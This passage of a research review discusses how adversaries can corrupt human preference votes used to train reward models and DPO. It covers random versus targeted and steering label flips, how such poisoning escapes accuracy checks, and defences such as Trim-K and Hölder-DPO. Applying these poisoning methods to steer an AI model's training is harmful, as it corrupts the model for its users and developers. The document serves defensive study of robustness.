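The guarantee covers strategic raters, who want an outcome they would enjoy more. Lying gains them little, so they have little reason to do it. An adversary may instead want a rival's model to fail, or may be paid to promote a particular one, and will lie whether or not the resulting answers suit their own taste.

The theorem sets no limit on the damage such a person can do to others. It also considers only one rater at a time, so a group that coordinates its lies might still gain. The method is designed to please the average account. If attackers control 40% of the accounts and always vote for the same kind of answer, the method counts their votes as the sincere preferences of 40% of the public.

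The median still limits how far a hostile minority can move each weight, but the bias can add up across features, as in the 100-feature example. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not prove an error bound for a given share of adversaries, and they treat resistance to corrupted data as a separate line of research.

### Swapping labels in a training set

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how corrupted votes affect ordinary reward models. Wu trained them on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between AI answers, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 0% to 50% of pairs, chosen at random. The networks were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma, with 2 billion.

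The two measures of quality responded very differently. Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model scored the preferred answer higher, stayed above 61% for DeBERTa until 30% of the labels were swapped, and reached chance level only at 50%. The reward margin, the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers, had halved by 16.3% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

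The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this. Random swaps have the same effect as Suh and colleagues' attackers, who only reverse the honest odds. While ε is below 50%, the swaps shrink the majority's lead without overturning it, so with enough data the model still ranks the pair correctly, but with a smaller difference in scores. At *p* = 0.90, that difference halves when about 19% of the labels are swapped, and for nearly tied answers it halves when 25% are. Gemma's 32.6% is higher than this formula allows, so the way the network learned must also have contributed.

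Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect corrupted labels. With 10% of labels swapped, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the model changed its predicted winner on 11% of pairs. About 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Statistical tests on repeated training runs detected even 10% corruption, but they require several trained models or a clean one for comparison, which a developer may not have.

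Wu also tested how swapped labels affect the choice of answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, a corrupted reward model picked one, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels scored the pick. When half of the labels had been swapped, the picks were no better than random. Yet the corrupted model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. The model trained on random labels tended to prefer longer answers, so its scores were not pure noise.

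Asking raters to confirm their votes may not reveal swaps. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time.

### Random and targeted corruption

Random swaps are a mild attack because they affect every kind of pair equally. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both networks lost almost all of the reward signal. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact. DeBERTa's predicted winner changed on 40% of pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. So corrupting 30% of the votes can be fairly harmless or can ruin the reward signal, depending on which votes are corrupted.

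*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) compares random and targeted vote flips in direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model on the votes themselves, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. The researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 votes from Reddit data in three ways: at random, on the pairs where a flip most affects training, and on pairs chosen to steer the model towards an attacker's goal.

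They then measured how far each trained model was from one trained on clean votes, using KL divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions. Zero means no difference:

| Training method | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Steering flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for a known rate of random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Less weight for votes that the model finds unlikely | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
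| Allowance for shifts in the data (WDPO) | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a pull towards the starting model | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

With ordinary DPO, flips meant to steer the model did seven times as much damage as the same number of random flips. The correction for random flips worked best against those but worst against steering flips, because it relies on the flips being independent of the data. WDPO ended up 0.096 away from the clean model even without an attack, although its results look steady. The experiment used a simplified model that learns only 384 weights on fixed features, so the figures may not carry over to full language models.

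### How Trim-K works

Trim-K is Yang and colleagues' own defence. In their simplified model, flipping a vote changes its contribution to training by a fixed amount that depends only on how different the two answers' features are. The analyst can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training, without knowing which votes are false. Trim-K removes the *K* votes whose flips would have the largest effects, where *K* is an upper limit on the number of flips, and trains on the rest.

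Whichever *K* votes the attackers flip, the error in the training gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) is at most

(*Ks* + *S*)/*N* + *Ks*/(*N* − *K*).

Here *N* is the number of votes, *s* is the largest effect among the votes that remain, and *S* is the sum of the effects removed. The first part accounts for the honest information lost by trimming, and the second accounts for flipped votes that remain after trimming.

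This bound covers targeted attacks, but it does not show that trimming helps. By the same reasoning, *K* flips can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most *S*/*N*, which is always smaller than the bound for Trim-K. The evidence that trimming helps therefore comes from the experiments, where Trim-K did very well when the flipped votes were the ones it removes. In the steering attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped votes and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Adding a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point helped against that attack but worsened the result under random flips.

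### Losses that ignore unlikely votes

Other defences change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sorts these methods into two groups. Some assume a particular pattern of false votes, which may be unrealistic, while others minimize the loss on the worst distribution of data within some distance of the recorded one.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, aimed for a stronger property from classical robust statistics. An estimate is *redescending* if a false value loses all influence once it is extreme enough. The median is not redescending, because in the example with nine ratings, an entry of 8,446 still counted as one rating above the middle. The paper proves that ordinary DPO and four variants also lack this property, and that its own loss,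 Hölder-DPO, has it.

Hölder-DPO multiplies each vote's effect on training by the model's probability for that vote, raised to a power. With the default power of 2, the multiplier is 0.81 for a vote with a probability of 90% and 0.0001 for one with a probability of 1%.

This works well when false votes are implausible. The method's estimate of the corrupted share assumes that a good model would give flipped votes almost no probability, which is untrue for close comparisons. If honest raters prefer an answer 60% of the time, an honest vote for it has a multiplier of 0.36, and a flipped vote still has 0.16. Honest votes from the minority also get 0.16, so the loss gives less weight to genuine disagreement too.

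When up to 40% of the votes were flipped at random, models trained with Hölder-DPO beat those trained with the other losses. At 40%, for example, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO won 63% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 58% with ordinary DPO. The method's estimate of the corrupted share was less reliable. On one task with 40% of the votes flipped, it was 24% with the default power and 44% with a power of 8, so an analyst could not safely use it as an upper limit on ε.

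Most other tests of new losses also use random flips. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates whether each vote is correct, flipped or a near-tie, tested flip rates of 5% to 30%. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives uncertain votes less weight. On a set of mathematics problems, flipping 30% of the votes reduced its win rate from 62.8% to 51.3%, while ordinary DPO's fell from 58.7% to 42.1%. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) reports strong performance with 30% corrupted labels, but for models that control robots.

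A few researchers have considered flips that follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tested flips that depend on answer length and so train the model to prefer shorter answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for flips whose probability varies between pairs. Both kinds of flip are more realistic than uniform noise, but neither comes from an attacker who adapts to the defence.

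### Why these guarantees are not breakdown points

Neither Fujisawa and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues prove a breakdown point. The redescending property describes the effect of a very small share of flipped votes, using a straight-line approximation like Hampel's, so it doesn't show how large a share the method can withstand. Yang and colleagues' bound allows for many flips, but it grows with their number and doesn't give a share at which training starts to produce the wrong preferences.

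A better loss can't remove the limits that apply to votes. Suppose honest raters prefer cautious answers to confident ones by 60% to 40%, and attackers flip 10% of all votes on such pairs. The mirror argument then applies, and no loss can recover the preference from those votes. Other votes can help only if the analyst has reason to think they reflect the same preference and that the attackers haven't corrupted them too.
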